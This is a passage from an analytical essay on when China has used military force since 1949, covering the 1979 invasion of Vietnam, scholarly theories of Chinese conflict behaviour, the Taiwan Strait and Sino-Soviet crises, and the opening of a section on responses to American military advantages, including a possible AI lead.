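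According to Garver, Mao weighed mainly diplomatic dangers in October 1962: India's prestige and the likely reactions of Washington, Moscow and the newly independent countries. He seems to have given little thought to what India would do with its army over the next twenty years. If Chinese leaders reason the same way again, serious long-term consequences may not deter them from a short, punishing attack.

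## The invasion of Vietnam, 1979

In February 1979 China invaded Vietnam, its ally until a few years earlier, and withdrew within a month. Vietnam had just signed a treaty with the Soviet Union, which kept 54 divisions along the borders of China and Mongolia. China attacked Vietnam even though its leaders feared the Soviet Union much more.

### An ally turned enemy

China had helped Vietnam's communists fight France and then the United States, and by its own count gave them $20 billion in aid over two decades. Relations collapsed after North Vietnam conquered the South in 1975. Vietnam turned to the Soviet Union for aid, drove out many ethnic Chinese residents and quarreled with China over the border, where China counted 752 clashes in 1977 and 1,100 in 1978. In June 1978 Vietnam joined the Soviet trade bloc, and on 3 November it signed a treaty with the Soviet Union. In late December it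 invaded Cambodia, whose communist rulers, the Khmer Rouge, were Chinese allies.

Chinese leaders assumed that Moscow was behind Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia. But the historian Xiaoming Zhang notes in *Deng Xiaoping and China's Decision to go to War with Vietnam* (2010) that Western scholars have found no evidence of a Soviet role in Hanoi's decision. Beijing could see what Vietnam was doing but may have imagined a larger plan behind it than existed, as with India and Tibet in 1962.

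In December 1978 the Party made economic growth its first priority, and Deng wanted American technology and investment to speed it up. China and the United States established diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979, after Deng agreed to put off a dispute over American arms sales to Taiwan. China invaded Vietnam seven weeks later. *Logics of War in the Era of Reform and Opening* (Kelly 2024), a study of declassified papers, finds that Deng presented the war as a way to protect the reforms. He argued that growth required stable surroundings, that Vietnam and the Soviet Union were threatening that stability, and that a short war would help secure it.

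### From one regiment to an invasion

The plan for war began with a border incident. In August 1978 Vietnamese soldiers attacked a Chinese patrol near Friendship Pass, and two weeks later more than 200 Vietnamese troops occupied a ridge that China considered its own. In September the PLA's General Staff, which Deng headed, met to discuss a response. The first proposal was to wipe out a single Vietnamese regiment in Trung Khanh, an isolated border county. After a day reviewing intelligence, including reports that Vietnam was about to invade Cambodia, most of the officers thought such an attack was too small to affect Vietnam's behavior in the region. They recommended hitting regular army units over a wider area.

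China's plan grew over several meetings. On 23 November the General Staff proposed destroying one or two Vietnamese divisions in three to five days. On 7 December the Central Military Commission approved a limited war. On 31 December, after Vietnam had invaded Cambodia, Deng formally proposed a punitive war to the Politburo. The Politburo raised the target to between three and five divisions, lengthened the operation by 15 to 20 days and added an attack through Laos toward Dien Bien Phu. Its members dropped the Laos attack in January, probably because Vietnam already held most of Cambodia and they doubted that pressure from the north would change that.

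Zhang pieced this sequence together mainly from officers' memoirs and Chinese military histories. It shows that the PLA was preparing a major campaign weeks before Vietnam invaded Cambodia, so that invasion was not China's original reason for going to war, although PLA officers had expected it since September.

Deng ranked third in the Party, behind Hua Guofeng and the aging Marshal Ye Jianying, but a Party meeting in December had strengthened his position. Because he controlled the General Staff, he could have the army prepare for war before the Politburo had formally considered it. Ye reportedly opposed the war and was in Shanghai when the Politburo met on 31 December. Xu Xiangqian, the defense minister, disliked aligning with the United States but eventually helped plan the attack. Everyone at the meeting, including Hua, seems to have supported Deng.

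Zhang therefore rejects Scobell's claim that the leaders were split over the war, and finds no serious debate like the one in October 1950. The evidence for this consensus is thin, though, because the Chinese archives are closed and the published biographies of Ye and other marshals leave out their part in the war. Even so, nobody seems to have slowed Deng down by objecting to the policy. The invasion was delayed from January to February because Zhang Zhen, the head of logistics, was so shocked by how unprepared the troops were that he asked for another month.

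Deng gave three reasons for the war in a speech to the Central Committee on 16 March, the day the last troops came home. He said China had to lead the struggle against Soviet expansion because the United States, Japan and Europe were afraid of war. He also said China's modernization would not be safe if the Soviet Union and Vietnam could squeeze it from both sides. Finally, he said the PLA had not fought a war in thirty years, by his count, and he could not be sure it was still good enough. The first two reasons match what he said before the war. The third sounds more like an afterthought, since by then it was clear how badly the army had done, but he had worried about the state of the PLA for some time.

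### Planning around the Soviet Union

China's leaders worried most about a Soviet attack from the north. The General Staff considered three ways Moscow might respond: a large invasion that could reach Beijing, raids on Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia by armed exiles, or border skirmishes. It judged that two-thirds of the Soviet divisions were short of men and equipment. A major attack would require moving troops from Europe, which would leave the Soviet Union exposed there.

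The limits on the war fit this analysis. Zhang's earlier article, *China's 1979 War with Vietnam*, reports that Chinese planners thought the Soviets would need at least 14 days to respond. The commission's order of 8 December restricted the war to two weeks and to within 50 kilometers of the border. The Politburo later decided that the PLA would stop and withdraw, whatever the results, once it had taken the provincial capitals Lang Son and Cao Bang. The air force could not leave Chinese airspace without the commission's permission.

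China still prepared in case its estimate was wrong. It put troops in the north and northwest on higher alert and ordered them to hold firm if the Soviets invaded. Some Western histories say it also moved hundreds of thousands of civilians away from the Soviet border, though Zhang does not mention this. The leaders had therefore accepted some risk of war with a nuclear superpower, but they thought it was low and tried to finish the invasion before the risk could grow.

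### What Deng told other governments

Deng announced his intentions beforehand to leaders in Washington and Tokyo. In Washington on 29 January he told President Jimmy Carter that China had to give Vietnam "an appropriate limited lesson." Carter replied the next morning from a prepared text, calling an attack a serious mistake and strongly urging Deng not to go ahead. In Tokyo on 7 February Deng told Japan's prime minister that China would consider American opinion but solve the problem itself, according to a Japanese record, the Wilson Center's *General Meeting of Prime Minister and Vice Premier Deng* (1979). He added that China always did what it said it would do and did not act recklessly.

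Two days before the attack, Deng wrote in *Oral Message From Chinese Vice Premier Deng Xiaoping to President Carter* (1979) that Vietnamese provocations had forced China to act in self-defense. He promised a limited operation and said that China sought only "a tranquil border." On 19 February, with the fighting under way, he told a foreign visitor that Vietnam was "the Cuba of the East" and must be taught a lesson. China's Foreign Ministry sent provincial officials a summary of that conversation, *Vice Premier Deng Xiaoping Discusses the Vietnam Issue with a Foreign Guest* (1979), for internal study. Deng used almost the same words in public and in private, and they described China's actions fairly accurately.

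Some observers misread Deng anyway. On American television in late January, he said only that China would take no rash action and that what the Chinese say counts. In the discussion afterward on PBS's *An interview with Deng*, the Washington Post's Hong Kong bureau chief said he was still waiting for a stern official warning like those of 1950 and 1962. Without one, he and others had suspected that the troop buildup was a bluff. Deng's remarks about teaching Vietnam a lesson were also a warning, but he made them in person during a goodwill tour.

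Deng's warnings were also better evidence of a decision to go to war than Zhou Enlai's warning of October 1950. Zhou spoke before his colleagues had agreed to fight, while Deng spoke about a month after the Politburo had backed the war. Their warnings sounded about equally serious, so a forecaster would have needed to know how far the decision had progressed in Beijing to tell them apart.

Kelly thinks Washington missed a chance to change Deng's mind. Carter objected to the invasion, but he did not say that China might lose access to American technology, which Deng badly wanted. He also offered to share intelligence, and Deng took the mixed message as consent. Deng later told the Central Committee that the Americans spoke one way in public and another in private, and that they had told China that none of the 54 Soviet divisions was at full strength. American reassurance had also removed a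 reason for Chinese caution in 1962. But the PLA had been preparing for almost two months when Deng met Carter, and Deng's subordinates remembered him as rarely reversing a decision. A threat to withhold technology might have made him pause, but a more strongly worded objection would have been less likely to.

### Four weeks of fighting

China assembled more than 320,000 troops near the border, over a quarter of the PLA's field armies. Deng put Xu Shiyou in charge of the eastern half of the front and Yang Dezhi in charge of the western half, with little coordination between them. Xu described his method as using a butcher's knife to kill a chick. His troops were to break through weak points with overwhelming force, split the defenders into small groups and destroy them.

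On 17 February the PLA attacked along a 900-kilometer front. Vietnam's premier and its army chief of staff were in Cambodia. One senior Vietnamese diplomat said Hanoi had expected an attack, but not one this large. By 25 February the Chinese had taken Cao Bang, Lao Cai and the border town of Dong Dang. Six divisions then attacked Lang Son, which guards the road to Hanoi, and captured its northern half on 2 March.

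The operation was supposed to stop that day. But Hanoi would not admit that it had lost the city, so Xu sent his troops across the river to take the rest of it and threaten the road south. Beijing approved his decision and announced a withdrawal on 5 March. On the way out, Chinese troops demolished military installations near the border. The last of them left on 16 March. The limits on the operation mostly held, but a field commander had stretched them to show that China was winning.

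The PLA performed poorly. Two divisions were supposed to cut off Cao Bang within 24 hours but got stuck in roadless mountains, where Vietnamese militia ambushed them. Xu held back his attack for days before learning that only a small force was defending the city. Chinese planners had counted on outnumbering the Vietnamese by eight to one. They had left out the militia, whose 40,000 to 50,000 members around Cao Bang cut the advantage to two to one. Some Chinese maps were based on a French edition from 1938. Infantrymen who had never trained with tanks tied themselves to the vehicles with ropes to avoid falling off, and then could not get down when the enemy opened fire. Front-line commanders asked several times for air support, but the General Staff refused, presumably to keep the war from spreading.

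Estimates of the losses vary widely. The CIA's *Chinese Attack on Vietnam* (1979) contains China's account, as its ambassador gave it to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, with comments by CIA analysts. *How China Wins* (Gin, 2016), a US Army study, adds the recollection of a retired PLA officer who fought in the war.

| Estimate | Chinese losses | Vietnamese losses |
|---|---|---|
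| Chinese ambassador, March 1979 | About 10,000 killed or wounded | About 50,000 |
| CIA, April 1979 | Higher than the ambassador's figure | 34,000–45,000 |
| Hanoi Radio, March 1979 | 42,000 killed or wounded | – |
| Later Chinese sources, cited by Zhang | 6,900 killed, about 15,000 wounded | 57,000 killed or wounded |
| King Chen, cited by Zhang | About 25,000 killed, 37,000 wounded | – |
| Retired PLA officer, cited by Gin | About 32,000 killed | – |

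The later Chinese figure for the wounded has some support. Military hospitals in the eastern region recorded 10,202 wounded soldiers, and unofficial Chinese sources give 5,074 wounded in the west, or about 15,000 in total. The figure of 32,000 killed is hard to reconcile with these numbers, since armies usually have more wounded than dead. But all these records are Chinese, and Beijing roughly doubled its own total within weeks of the ambassador's briefing. China probably lost about 20,000 killed and wounded if its records are complete, and well over that if they are incomplete.

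### The results against the aims

China and Vietnam kept fighting along their border after the war, with at least six major clashes between 1980 and 1987, and nobody in Beijing seems to have expected this. Vietnam also kept its army in Cambodia until 1989, as Carter had warned it would. Zhang says that Chinese leaders had hoped for a withdrawal but never expected a quick one. The attack did help the Khmer Rouge survive and go on fighting.

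The invasion had mixed results against the Soviet Union. Moscow did not attack China, which showed that its treaty with Vietnam gave Hanoi less protection than Hanoi had hoped. But China had gone to war partly because it feared encirclement, and the war helped bring Soviet forces to its south. Moscow sent long-range bombers and warships to the region, and according to the Nautilus Institute's *1979 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000), the invasion gave it grounds to set up a base at Cam Ranh Bay in Vietnam.

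Relations with Washington went better than Deng could reasonably have hoped. The American treasury secretary visited Beijing during the war, and on 1 March the two countries opened embassies in each other's capitals. China also kept its access to foreign technology and credit. Over the next decade, the threat of a second invasion forced Vietnam to keep a large army on its northern border while also fighting in Cambodia, which badly strained its economy.

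China's punishment did real damage to Vietnam but did not change the behavior that had provoked it. According to ChinaFile's *'We're Very Sexy People'*, Vietnam's premier, Pham Van Dong, boasted to a Mongolian leader in December 1979 that Vietnam had been the one to teach China a lesson. After China's 1962 attack, India had at least stopped setting up forward posts. A limited attack seems to work better when the target can comply by staying where it is than when it must give up a country it has just conquered.

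### Why Beijing counted it as a success

On 16 March the Central Committee told Party members that the war had achieved all its objectives. It said that some foreign governments had condemned China but most did not mean it. The Party's propaganda department wrote in a secret report that China had shamed the Soviet "polar bear" when no other country had dared to stand up to it.

The Party issued these judgments too early to know whether the border would stay quiet, and it had obvious reasons to declare victory. But Zhang thinks the leaders believed much of what they said because, as Scobell also found, they judge a war more by its political results than by its losses. Midway through the war, Deng told Japanese journalists that he did not need military achievements. The PLA's internal reviews support this reading. They openly described poor maps, logistics and coordination but did not treat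 these failures as evidence that the war had been a mistake.

By this standard, the main risks were that the Soviet Union would attack or the West would cut China off, and neither happened. Thousands of dead soldiers and a hostile neighbor mattered much less. Mao had weighed the risks similarly in 1962. A forecaster who expects heavy losses to deter Beijing may therefore be focusing on the wrong deterrent, since the prospect of a wider war or economic isolation would probably matter more.

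Deng predicted Soviet behavior correctly, but one success doesn't show how large the risk was. CIA analysts thought that China had taken a major gamble, and that its leaders came away more confident that a short invasion would not cut off their access to foreign credit and technology.

### Punishment, prevention or a signal

The invasion took the form of a punitive war, but Zhang doubts that punishment was the main purpose, because China would have hit harder if it had wanted to teach Vietnam a harsh lesson. Deng told American senators in April 1979 that he had acted from "the high plane of global strategy" and not because of events in Indochina. His foreign policy adviser, Li Shenzhi, later called the attack "a vital move" to prove that China and the United States had the same interests.

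China also had a preventive motive. Kelly describes a "window logic" in the Party's thinking, in which leaders use force because they expect their position to worsen or an opportunity to close. Deng believed another world war was inevitable, and he wanted to delay it until at least the end of the century so that China could modernize first. But a preventive war normally aims to weaken a rival that is growing stronger, and the invasion left Soviet power untouched and did not try to break Vietnam's.

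Some historians explain the war by domestic politics instead. Zhang Sheng, a General Staff officer at the time, thought Deng probably used it to regain control of the PLA, whose senior officers were still fighting over who had done what in the Cultural Revolution, Mao's decade of purges. The war may well have helped him do this, but this is a weak explanation for the decision to invade, because the planning had begun with the border incidents in August and September.

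China's motives for the invasion seem to have multiplied as the plan developed. Staff officers wanted to punish border attacks, Vietnam's coming invasion of Cambodia gave them a reason to plan a larger operation, and Deng saw that the same operation could impress Washington and embarrass Moscow. Deng made the decision, and he probably cared most about the signal to the two superpowers.

Kelly sees this as a warning to countries near China that are strengthening military ties with the United States. If Beijing fears that a superpower is encircling it, the local partner may be in more danger than the superpower. The warning applies best to a country that already has a territorial dispute with China, as Vietnam did. Vietnam had also just overthrown a Chinese ally, and the Soviet army, its protector, was thousands of kilometers from the battlefield. An American ally with US troops on its soil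 would, by contrast, be a much riskier target.

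## Patterns across all Chinese uses of force since 1949

The wars of 1950, 1962 and 1979 were the PRC's largest, but China has also used force many times on a smaller scale, mostly over disputed land and islands. Comparing these episodes with the quieter years between them gives a better idea of when China fights. In the two best-known comparisons, China usually fought because its leaders thought their position was getting worse. One comparison covers China's overall security, and the other its position in a particular dispute.

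### Closing windows

Christensen had found a preventive motive in China's decision to fight in Korea, and in *Windows and War* (2006) he extended it to the PRC's wider record. Leaders with this motive may attack even if their chances are poor, because they expect worse chances later, as in the "window logic" that Kelly found in the Party's thinking. Christensen had already written in *Tracking China's Security Relations* (2001) that China most often used force to slow, halt or reverse trends that its leaders thought would harm its long-term security. He named the Taiwan Strait in 1954–55 and 1995–96, India in 1962, the Soviet Union in 1969 and Vietnam in 1979. He argued that China didn't need to be the stronger side in such cases because it was trying to coerce its opponents, not conquer them.

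This version of the theory would easily cover a rival's technological lead, and analysts still use it, as FPRI's *China's Closing Window* (2025) does for China today. But it is so broad that it is hard to test. A large country nearly always faces some unfavorable trend, and a list of wars can't show how often its leaders worried about one without using force. Johnston criticized Gerald Segal's *Defending China* (1985) on similar grounds, because it examined nine cases in which China used force and none in which it held back.

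Christensen himself describes a time when Beijing was pessimistic but did not fight. In early 2000 Chinese analysts seemed to think a war over Taiwan was quite likely at some point. NATO had just fought Serbia on behalf of separatists in Kosovo, and Taiwan's president had described relations with the mainland as state-to-state. In February Beijing announced that it might use force if Taipei refused indefinitely to discuss unification. By 2001 the mood had improved, though Christensen suspected that Beijing's patience also reflected the PLA's lack of readiness.

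### Bargaining power in one dispute

Fravel narrowed the idea to a state's bargaining power in a single territorial dispute. That power depends on the two things he measured in the Indian case, how much of the disputed land the state holds and how well its military can reach all of it, including the parts it doesn't hold. A state that is strong in both can expect a good settlement from talks, while a state that is weak in both has little hope of one.

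Fravel's theory attributes the timing of China's uses of force to changes in the strength of its territorial claims. A claim that is weak but stable gives leaders no particular reason to fight in any given year. If the other side moves in troops, builds roads or holds elections on the disputed land, leaders may conclude that they are losing and that waiting would be worse than fighting. They can then seize land themselves or attack to show that they will defend their claim. Taiwan's importance can't explain why China started crises over it in 1954, 1958 and 1995 and not in other years, because Taiwan has mattered enormously to the Party since 1949.

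A decline has a greater effect when the land is valuable, and its value can rise if somebody finds oil there. The effect is also greater when leaders face other threats at home or abroad, because they then tend to assume that their opponent is exploiting their weakness and will continue unless stopped. China's leaders saw India's outposts this way in 1962.

The conflict over the Paracel Islands shows how these factors work together. In 1959 South Vietnam arrested Chinese fishermen and drove them off several of the islands. China's position worsened, but its navy was too weak to respond. In the early 1970s the prospect of oil made islands in the South China Sea more valuable, and by 1973 the Philippines and South Vietnam had occupied eleven features in the Spratlys, where China held nothing. China sent more fishermen to the Paracels. When South Vietnam evicted them in January 1974, Chinese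 ships arrived, fought the South Vietnamese navy and took the rest of the islands. South Vietnam's weakness gave China an opportunity, as other scholars have stressed, but Fravel can explain why China wanted to take it. He also doubts that China planned the battle, since some of its ships had to come from a base more than 850 nautical miles away.

### Sixteen uses of force

Fravel counts 23 territorial disputes involving China between 1949 and 2005. China offered concessions in 17 of them and used force a total of 16 times in six of them. The land it took by force was less than 3 percent of the land it contested.

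| Dispute | Uses of force | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5 | Clashes over coastal islands, 1950–54; shelling of Jinmen, 1954; seizure of the Dachens, 1955; shelling of Jinmen and Matzu, 1958; missile tests, 1995–96 |
| Indian border | 4 | Expansion in Aksai Chin, 1959–61; war, 1962; Nathu La, 1967; occupation of Sumdurong Chu, 1986 |
| Vietnamese border | 3 | Assaults on hilltops, 1980, 1981 and 1984 |
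| Spratly Islands | 2 | Occupation of six features, 1988; occupation of Mischief Reef, 1994 |
| Paracel Islands | 1 | Seizure of the Crescent Group, 1974 |
| Soviet border | 1 | Ambush on Zhenbao Island, 1969 |

These totals depend on Fravel's coding rules. An episode counts if China used at least a battalion (several hundred soldiers) or its naval equivalent to occupy territory or carry out a blockade, raid, clash or war. He set this minimum to include only uses of force that top leaders had clearly authorized. Smaller clashes count only if China seized disputed land.

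Fravel also counts a use of force only if China was fighting for territory. He therefore leaves out the 1965 clashes with India, when China was trying to help Pakistan, and the 1979 invasion of Vietnam, which he attributes mainly to a wish to deter Soviet and Vietnamese expansion. He omits the Korean War because China claimed no land there. Only one of the three famous wars, the 1962 war with India, is in the data behind the leading theory of when China uses force. Korea and Vietnam were the larger wars, and in both China was worried about a superpower gaining ground through a neighbor. Christensen's broader theory covers them, which is a point in its favor.

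The rule about aims is hard to apply consistently. Fravel counts the three assaults on Vietnamese hilltops in the 1980s, although he thinks China launched them for much the same reasons as the 1979 invasion. Godwin and Miller list ten main episodes, seven of which are in Fravel's data. Fravel splits one of those seven in two and adds eight others. From 1949 to 2005, his list gives one use of force every three and a half years, while theirs gives one every five or six. Anyone who quotes a base rate for Chinese uses of force should say which list it comes from.

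China's choice of opponents is more surprising than the number of times it fought. In land border disputes, it used force only against India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam, which were among the few neighbors strong enough to challenge it on the border. It often made generous offers to weaker neighbors such as Burma. Offshore, it fought where it held little or none of the territory it claimed. It did not use force over territory between March 1996 and 2005, while its navy was improving quickly.

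Decline seems to have given China's leaders a reason to fight, and they acted on it where they had enough local strength for a limited attack. They put up with losses in the Paracels in 1959 and in the Spratlys until 1988 because China couldn't reach the islands in force. The role of decline fits poorly with the view, which Johnston drew from the Military Classics, that China becomes more forceful as it grows stronger.

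### Shells and missiles in the Taiwan Strait

After the Korean War, the United States drew closer to the Nationalists on Taiwan, sending them more fighter aircraft from 1953 and beginning to discuss a defense treaty. It was also building a network of alliances around China. The Party's leaders feared that a treaty would make Taiwan's separation permanent, and on 7 July 1954 Mao told the Politburo that China had to prevent the treaty. The Politburo decided on a propaganda campaign to "liberate" Taiwan and on attacks against the Nationalists' coastal islands. Fravel notes that floods held up the artillery, delaying the shelling of Jinmen from early August to 3 September. The United States and Taiwan signed the treaty in December anyway.

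China's position kept getting worse. In March 1957 it learned that the United States planned to base nuclear-capable Matador missiles on Taiwan, within range of the mainland. American and Nationalist forces held exercises on the island and in the strait that November. Zhou Enlai's offer of peaceful unification had failed, and in December Beijing suspended its talks with Washington because the Americans had replaced their ambassador with a more junior official. The PLA began planning in January 1958 and submitted plans for an artillery blockade of Jinmen in April. On 23 August it opened fire on Jinmen and Matzu.

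The 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis is the closest China has come to using force in response to a new American weapon, but the link is weak. China waited 17 months after learning of the Matador missiles, and Fravel lists them among several developments that worried Beijing. The PLA shelled Nationalist islands rather than the missile bases. Two days into the attack, Mao said the main aim was to test American resolve. According to a General Staff officer, Mao thought China's restraint since 1954 had made it look "weak and easily bullied." The Matadors probably added to his sense that Taiwan was slipping away. They might not have led to any attack if they had gone to a country with which China had no territorial dispute.

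Mao ended the crisis when he began to fear that it might lead Washington to press the Nationalists to give up the coastal islands, which would cut the last physical link between Taiwan and the mainland. In the following years, American support for Taiwan leveled off and then shrank. China mostly stopped using force there for more than three decades, apart from symbolic shelling, which from 1961 delivered only propaganda leaflets.

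The third crisis began when Taiwan became a democracy. Support for independence on the island rose from 8 percent in 1989 to 27 percent in 1994. The United States agreed in 1992 to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters. In May 1995 it gave Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, a visa, a month after the American secretary of state had told China's foreign minister that doing so would be inconsistent with US policy. China began a series of military exercises that summer. In March 1996, just before Taiwan's presidential election, it fired missiles into waters near the island's two main ports and in effect blockaded them. Fravel includes the crisis but calls it borderline because China didn't attack anyone.

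According to Johnston's *China's Militarized Interstate Dispute Behaviour 1949–1992* (1998), many analysts in Beijing admitted in private that the missiles had won votes for Lee and alarmed China's neighbors. The only benefit they saw was that other governments would take China's next threat more seriously.

Two later crises over Taiwan's status ended without force, and Fravel gives much of the credit to American reassurance. In July 1999 Lee said that Taiwan and the mainland had a "special state-to-state relationship." President Bill Clinton telephoned China's president, Jiang Zemin, to repeat that the United States recognized one China, and sent envoys to both capitals. Washington responded similarly in August 2002, when Lee's successor, Chen Shui-bian, spoke of one country on each side of the strait. Reassurance could work because the trend that worried Beijing depended heavily on American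 support, and Washington could credibly say it was withholding that support.

China also kept its attacks indirect. Mao told his commander in 1958 that the shelling should hit Chiang Kai-shek directly and the Americans indirectly. According to Godwin and Miller, no crisis between China and the United States since Korea has turned into direct combat, partly because China recognized it was weaker. They caution that this record may not hold in a future crisis over Taiwan.

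### The ambush on Zhenbao Island

The Soviet Union was the strongest opponent China attacked over territory. Border talks stalled in 1964, and the Soviets then doubled their infantry divisions in the Far East and Mongolia. From early 1967 they patrolled the disputed areas aggressively. Their invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 suggested that Moscow might use force against other communist governments that defied it. China was in the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution when its troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao Island on 2 March 1969. The island was worth little, so in Fravel's terms the local military balance and the other threats must have mattered more.

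In *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, a ChinaTalk interview, Brown University political scientist Tyler Jost calls the ambush a miscalculation. Mao expected the Soviets to back off if China hit them first. Instead, they retaliated on the Ussuri, opened a second front on China's western border in August, and were making veiled nuclear threats by the fall. Historians disagree about how serious the threats were, but Beijing believed them. Jost finds no sign in Soviet records from before March that Moscow was about to attack, so Mao may have created the danger he was trying to prevent.

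Fravel judges the decision more favorably. He writes that China's position stabilized afterward, partly because the Soviets patrolled less aggressively, although they kept adding troops in the 1970s. The decision may therefore have brought Mao a calmer border as well as a nuclear scare.

Zhenbao is the best example in the data of China attacking a much stronger rival whose power nearby was growing. But Chinese troops attacked a patrol on land that China claimed and did not try to destroy the Soviet divisions that had changed the military balance.

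### More violent once a dispute begins

Johnston used a larger set of events, militarized interstate disputes, in which one state at least threatens another with force. The Correlates of War project has recorded them for most countries since the early nineteenth century. Between 1949 and 1992, China was involved in more of these disputes than any other major power except the United States. Johnston warned that this does not make China the second most aggressive power, because the count includes disputes that other countries started.

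He measured how far China went once it was in a dispute, using a hostility scale from 1 (no military response) through threats, displays and uses of force to 5 (war). China's average was higher than the norm for the countries he compared, and the American average was lower. He then multiplied each score by a number for the type of action, so that a threat of blockade scored 4 and using nuclear weapons in an all-out war would score 105. China still scored above average, and the gap was unlikely to be due to chance.

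This gives some support to Scobell's claim that Chinese leaders are quick to use force in a crisis. But many of China's disputes were about territory, which states everywhere tend to fight over, and this may partly explain its score. Johnston also assumed that coding errors in the data were random and would cancel out. *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Dataset, 1816-2014* (Gibler and Miller 2023) reports an "overwhelming number of errors" in the original records. Small differences between countries in the older data are therefore weak evidence.

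### Unrest, ideology and bad advice

China's record mostly contradicts the theory, held by some scholars, that governments start fights abroad to distract or rally people at home. Fravel, in *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation*, found that China's leaders were more likely to compromise over territory when they faced unrest. During the famine and revolts of the early 1960s, they signed border agreements with Burma, Nepal, North Korea, Mongolia, Pakistan and Afghanistan, but attacked India. Trouble at home seems to have made them more generous toward neighbors willing to settle, but harsher toward India, which they thought was taking advantage of it. The 1958 crisis fits the theory in part, because Mao timed the shelling to help arouse popular enthusiasm for the Great Leap Forward, but the PLA had been preparing since January.

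*The Taming of The Red Dragon* instead attributes China's uses of force to the worldview of Mao and his colleagues, who saw international politics as a violent struggle and wanted to overturn the existing order. It argues that China became less likely to use force after Mao died and it joined that order. Fravel's list supports this only weakly, with nine uses of force in the 27 years of Mao's rule and seven in the 29 years after it. Mao did take the greatest risks with nuclear powers. The list also has no cases after 1996, but that year was twenty years after his death.

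A leader's advisers may matter as well. *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* (Jost 2023) distinguishes three ways information can reach a leader. In an integrated system, diplomats, soldiers and spies all report to the leader and can challenge one another. In a siloed system, they report separately and can't check each other's claims. In a fragmented system, the leader largely shuts them out. Leaders often prefer the two worse systems because well-informed officials can become political threats.

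Jost tested this on 152 countries from 1946 to 2015 in *Bureaucracies at War* (2024). Jost found that states with integrated systems were more likely to achieve their aims in international crises, according to Mastro's *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (2025).

Jost's best Chinese comparison is between the ambush of 1969 and the invasion scare of 1962, when Chiang was preparing to attack the mainland. In 1962 Mao consulted widely. Foreign Ministry officials suspected that Chiang was acting without American support, and they proposed asking the Americans in Warsaw while the PLA mobilized openly. The American reply, approved by President John F. Kennedy, went to Mao, senior Politburo members and the intelligence service, and the crisis passed. By 1969 the Cultural Revolution had wrecked the Foreign Ministry. Jost told ChinaTalk that officials had learned to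 find out what Mao believed and confirm it, or to write reports too bland to get them into trouble.

Jost also blames poor information for the 1979 invasion. Deng and his colleagues modeled it on the 1962 war with India and assumed that a show of strength would change Vietnam's behavior as it had changed India's.

Mastro objects that officials often lack good information too, and that leaders can misread accurate reports because of what they already believe. Mao, for example, misjudged Nehru's plans for Tibet at a time when, by Jost's account, the system was still working fairly well. China also shelled Jinmen twice and attacked India under that system. Jost's theory is therefore better at predicting whether a Chinese attack will achieve its aims than whether China will attack.

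### Declines that passed without force

Fravel concedes that his theory can't explain three of the 16 cases, the hilltop assaults. He calls China's reasons for occupying Mischief Reef indeterminate and his account of Nathu La tentative, and he treats the island clashes of 1950–54 as a continuation of the civil war. In one of the remaining ten cases, the expansion in Aksai Chin, China was gaining land at India's expense, so about nine of the 16 fit well. That is a respectable result for a theory about secretive decisions, but it is weaker than the summary claim that decline best explains when China fights.

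China has also often refrained from using force when its position in a dispute weakened. Vietnam, Malaysia and the Philippines occupied 15 more features in the Spratlys between 1980 and 1988 before China took its first. *Explaining China's Escalation over the Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands* (Fravel, 2016) examines a more recent dispute, with Japan over islands that Japan controls. In 2012 the Japanese government bought three of them from their private owner. China saw this as a challenge to its already weak claim and escalated the dispute, but it did not attack. Such restraint is hard to explain because, as Fravel points out, there are usually several sufficient reasons for not fighting. Japan's strong navy, its large economy or its alliance with the United States might have been enough on its own.

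China also has more ways to respond than it used to. Ketian Zhang (2019) found that China used military coercion in the South China Sea in the 1990s but has relied mostly on nonmilitary pressure since 2007, even though its forces are much stronger. China may therefore now respond with trade sanctions to the kind of decline that might once have led it to use shelling.

The main risk in using any of these theories is identifying a decline only after the fighting has started. Fravel lists seven kinds of action by an opponent that can make leaders feel they are losing, including troop deployments, road building and elections. In most active disputes, at least one of these happens in any given year, so a historian who already knows that China attacked can nearly always find one. Chinese memoirs add to the problem because officers tend to say that the enemy forced them to act. Fravel guards against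 this by tracing quiet periods as well as violent ones, but he did not measure decline separately for every year of all 23 disputes.

Records made before an attack are more trustworthy than accounts published afterward. Mao told the Politburo what he feared about the American treaty with Taiwan two months before the shelling of Jinmen in 1954. By contrast, a General Staff officer's account of South Vietnam's designs on the Paracels in 1974 appeared 23 years later, in 1997.

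## Fear of backwardness and China's responses to American military technology

Most of China's uses of force since 1949 grew out of disputes over land or islands. An American lead in AI would more closely resemble the times when the United States gained a weapon or a way of fighting that China could not match, which has happened at least six times since 1949. When China's leaders explain why the country must keep up, they usually argue that history shows weak countries get attacked.

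### The century of humiliation

Chinese officials and schoolbooks call the years from the First Opium War to the founding of the PRC the *century of humiliation*. *The "Century of Humiliation" and China's National Narratives* (Kaufman, 2011) compares its role in the PRC's founding story to that of British taxation in America's. The period began in 1839, when Britain used gunboats to force China to accept the opium trade. Foreign powers then took control of ports along the coast and the Yangtze River. Japan, which the Chinese had regarded as an inferior younger brother, modernized faster, defeated China in the 1890s and took Taiwan. By the 1920s, China had lost control of about a third of its former territory.

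Chinese leaders have disagreed about when the humiliation ended. According to the international relations website E-IR, Chiang Kai-shek claimed to have ended it by defeating Japan in 1945. Mao claimed the credit four years later. Metcalf, in *The National Humiliation Narrative*, quotes him as saying that China had "stood up" and would no longer be "a nation subject to insult and humiliation." Kaufman found that Chinese elites almost unanimously thought the losses would not be made up for until Taiwan returned.

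Chinese thinkers have also disagreed about whom to blame. In the nineteenth century, many blamed China itself for being stagnant and complacent, and wanted it to become more like the West. By the 1920s, political parties were competing for the support of angry nationalists, and most of the parties blamed foreigners. Kaufman writes that Chinese thinkers agreed throughout that nations compete and that no nation can opt out.

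The Party gave the story much more prominence after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989. It expanded patriotic education in schools, and state media began promoting the story in the early 1990s, according to SCCEI's *How Do Narratives of Historical Victimization in China Shape National Identity*, a Stanford University research brief. The story helps the Party because the Party presents itself as the only modern Chinese party that stood up to foreign aggression.

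### "The backward get beaten"

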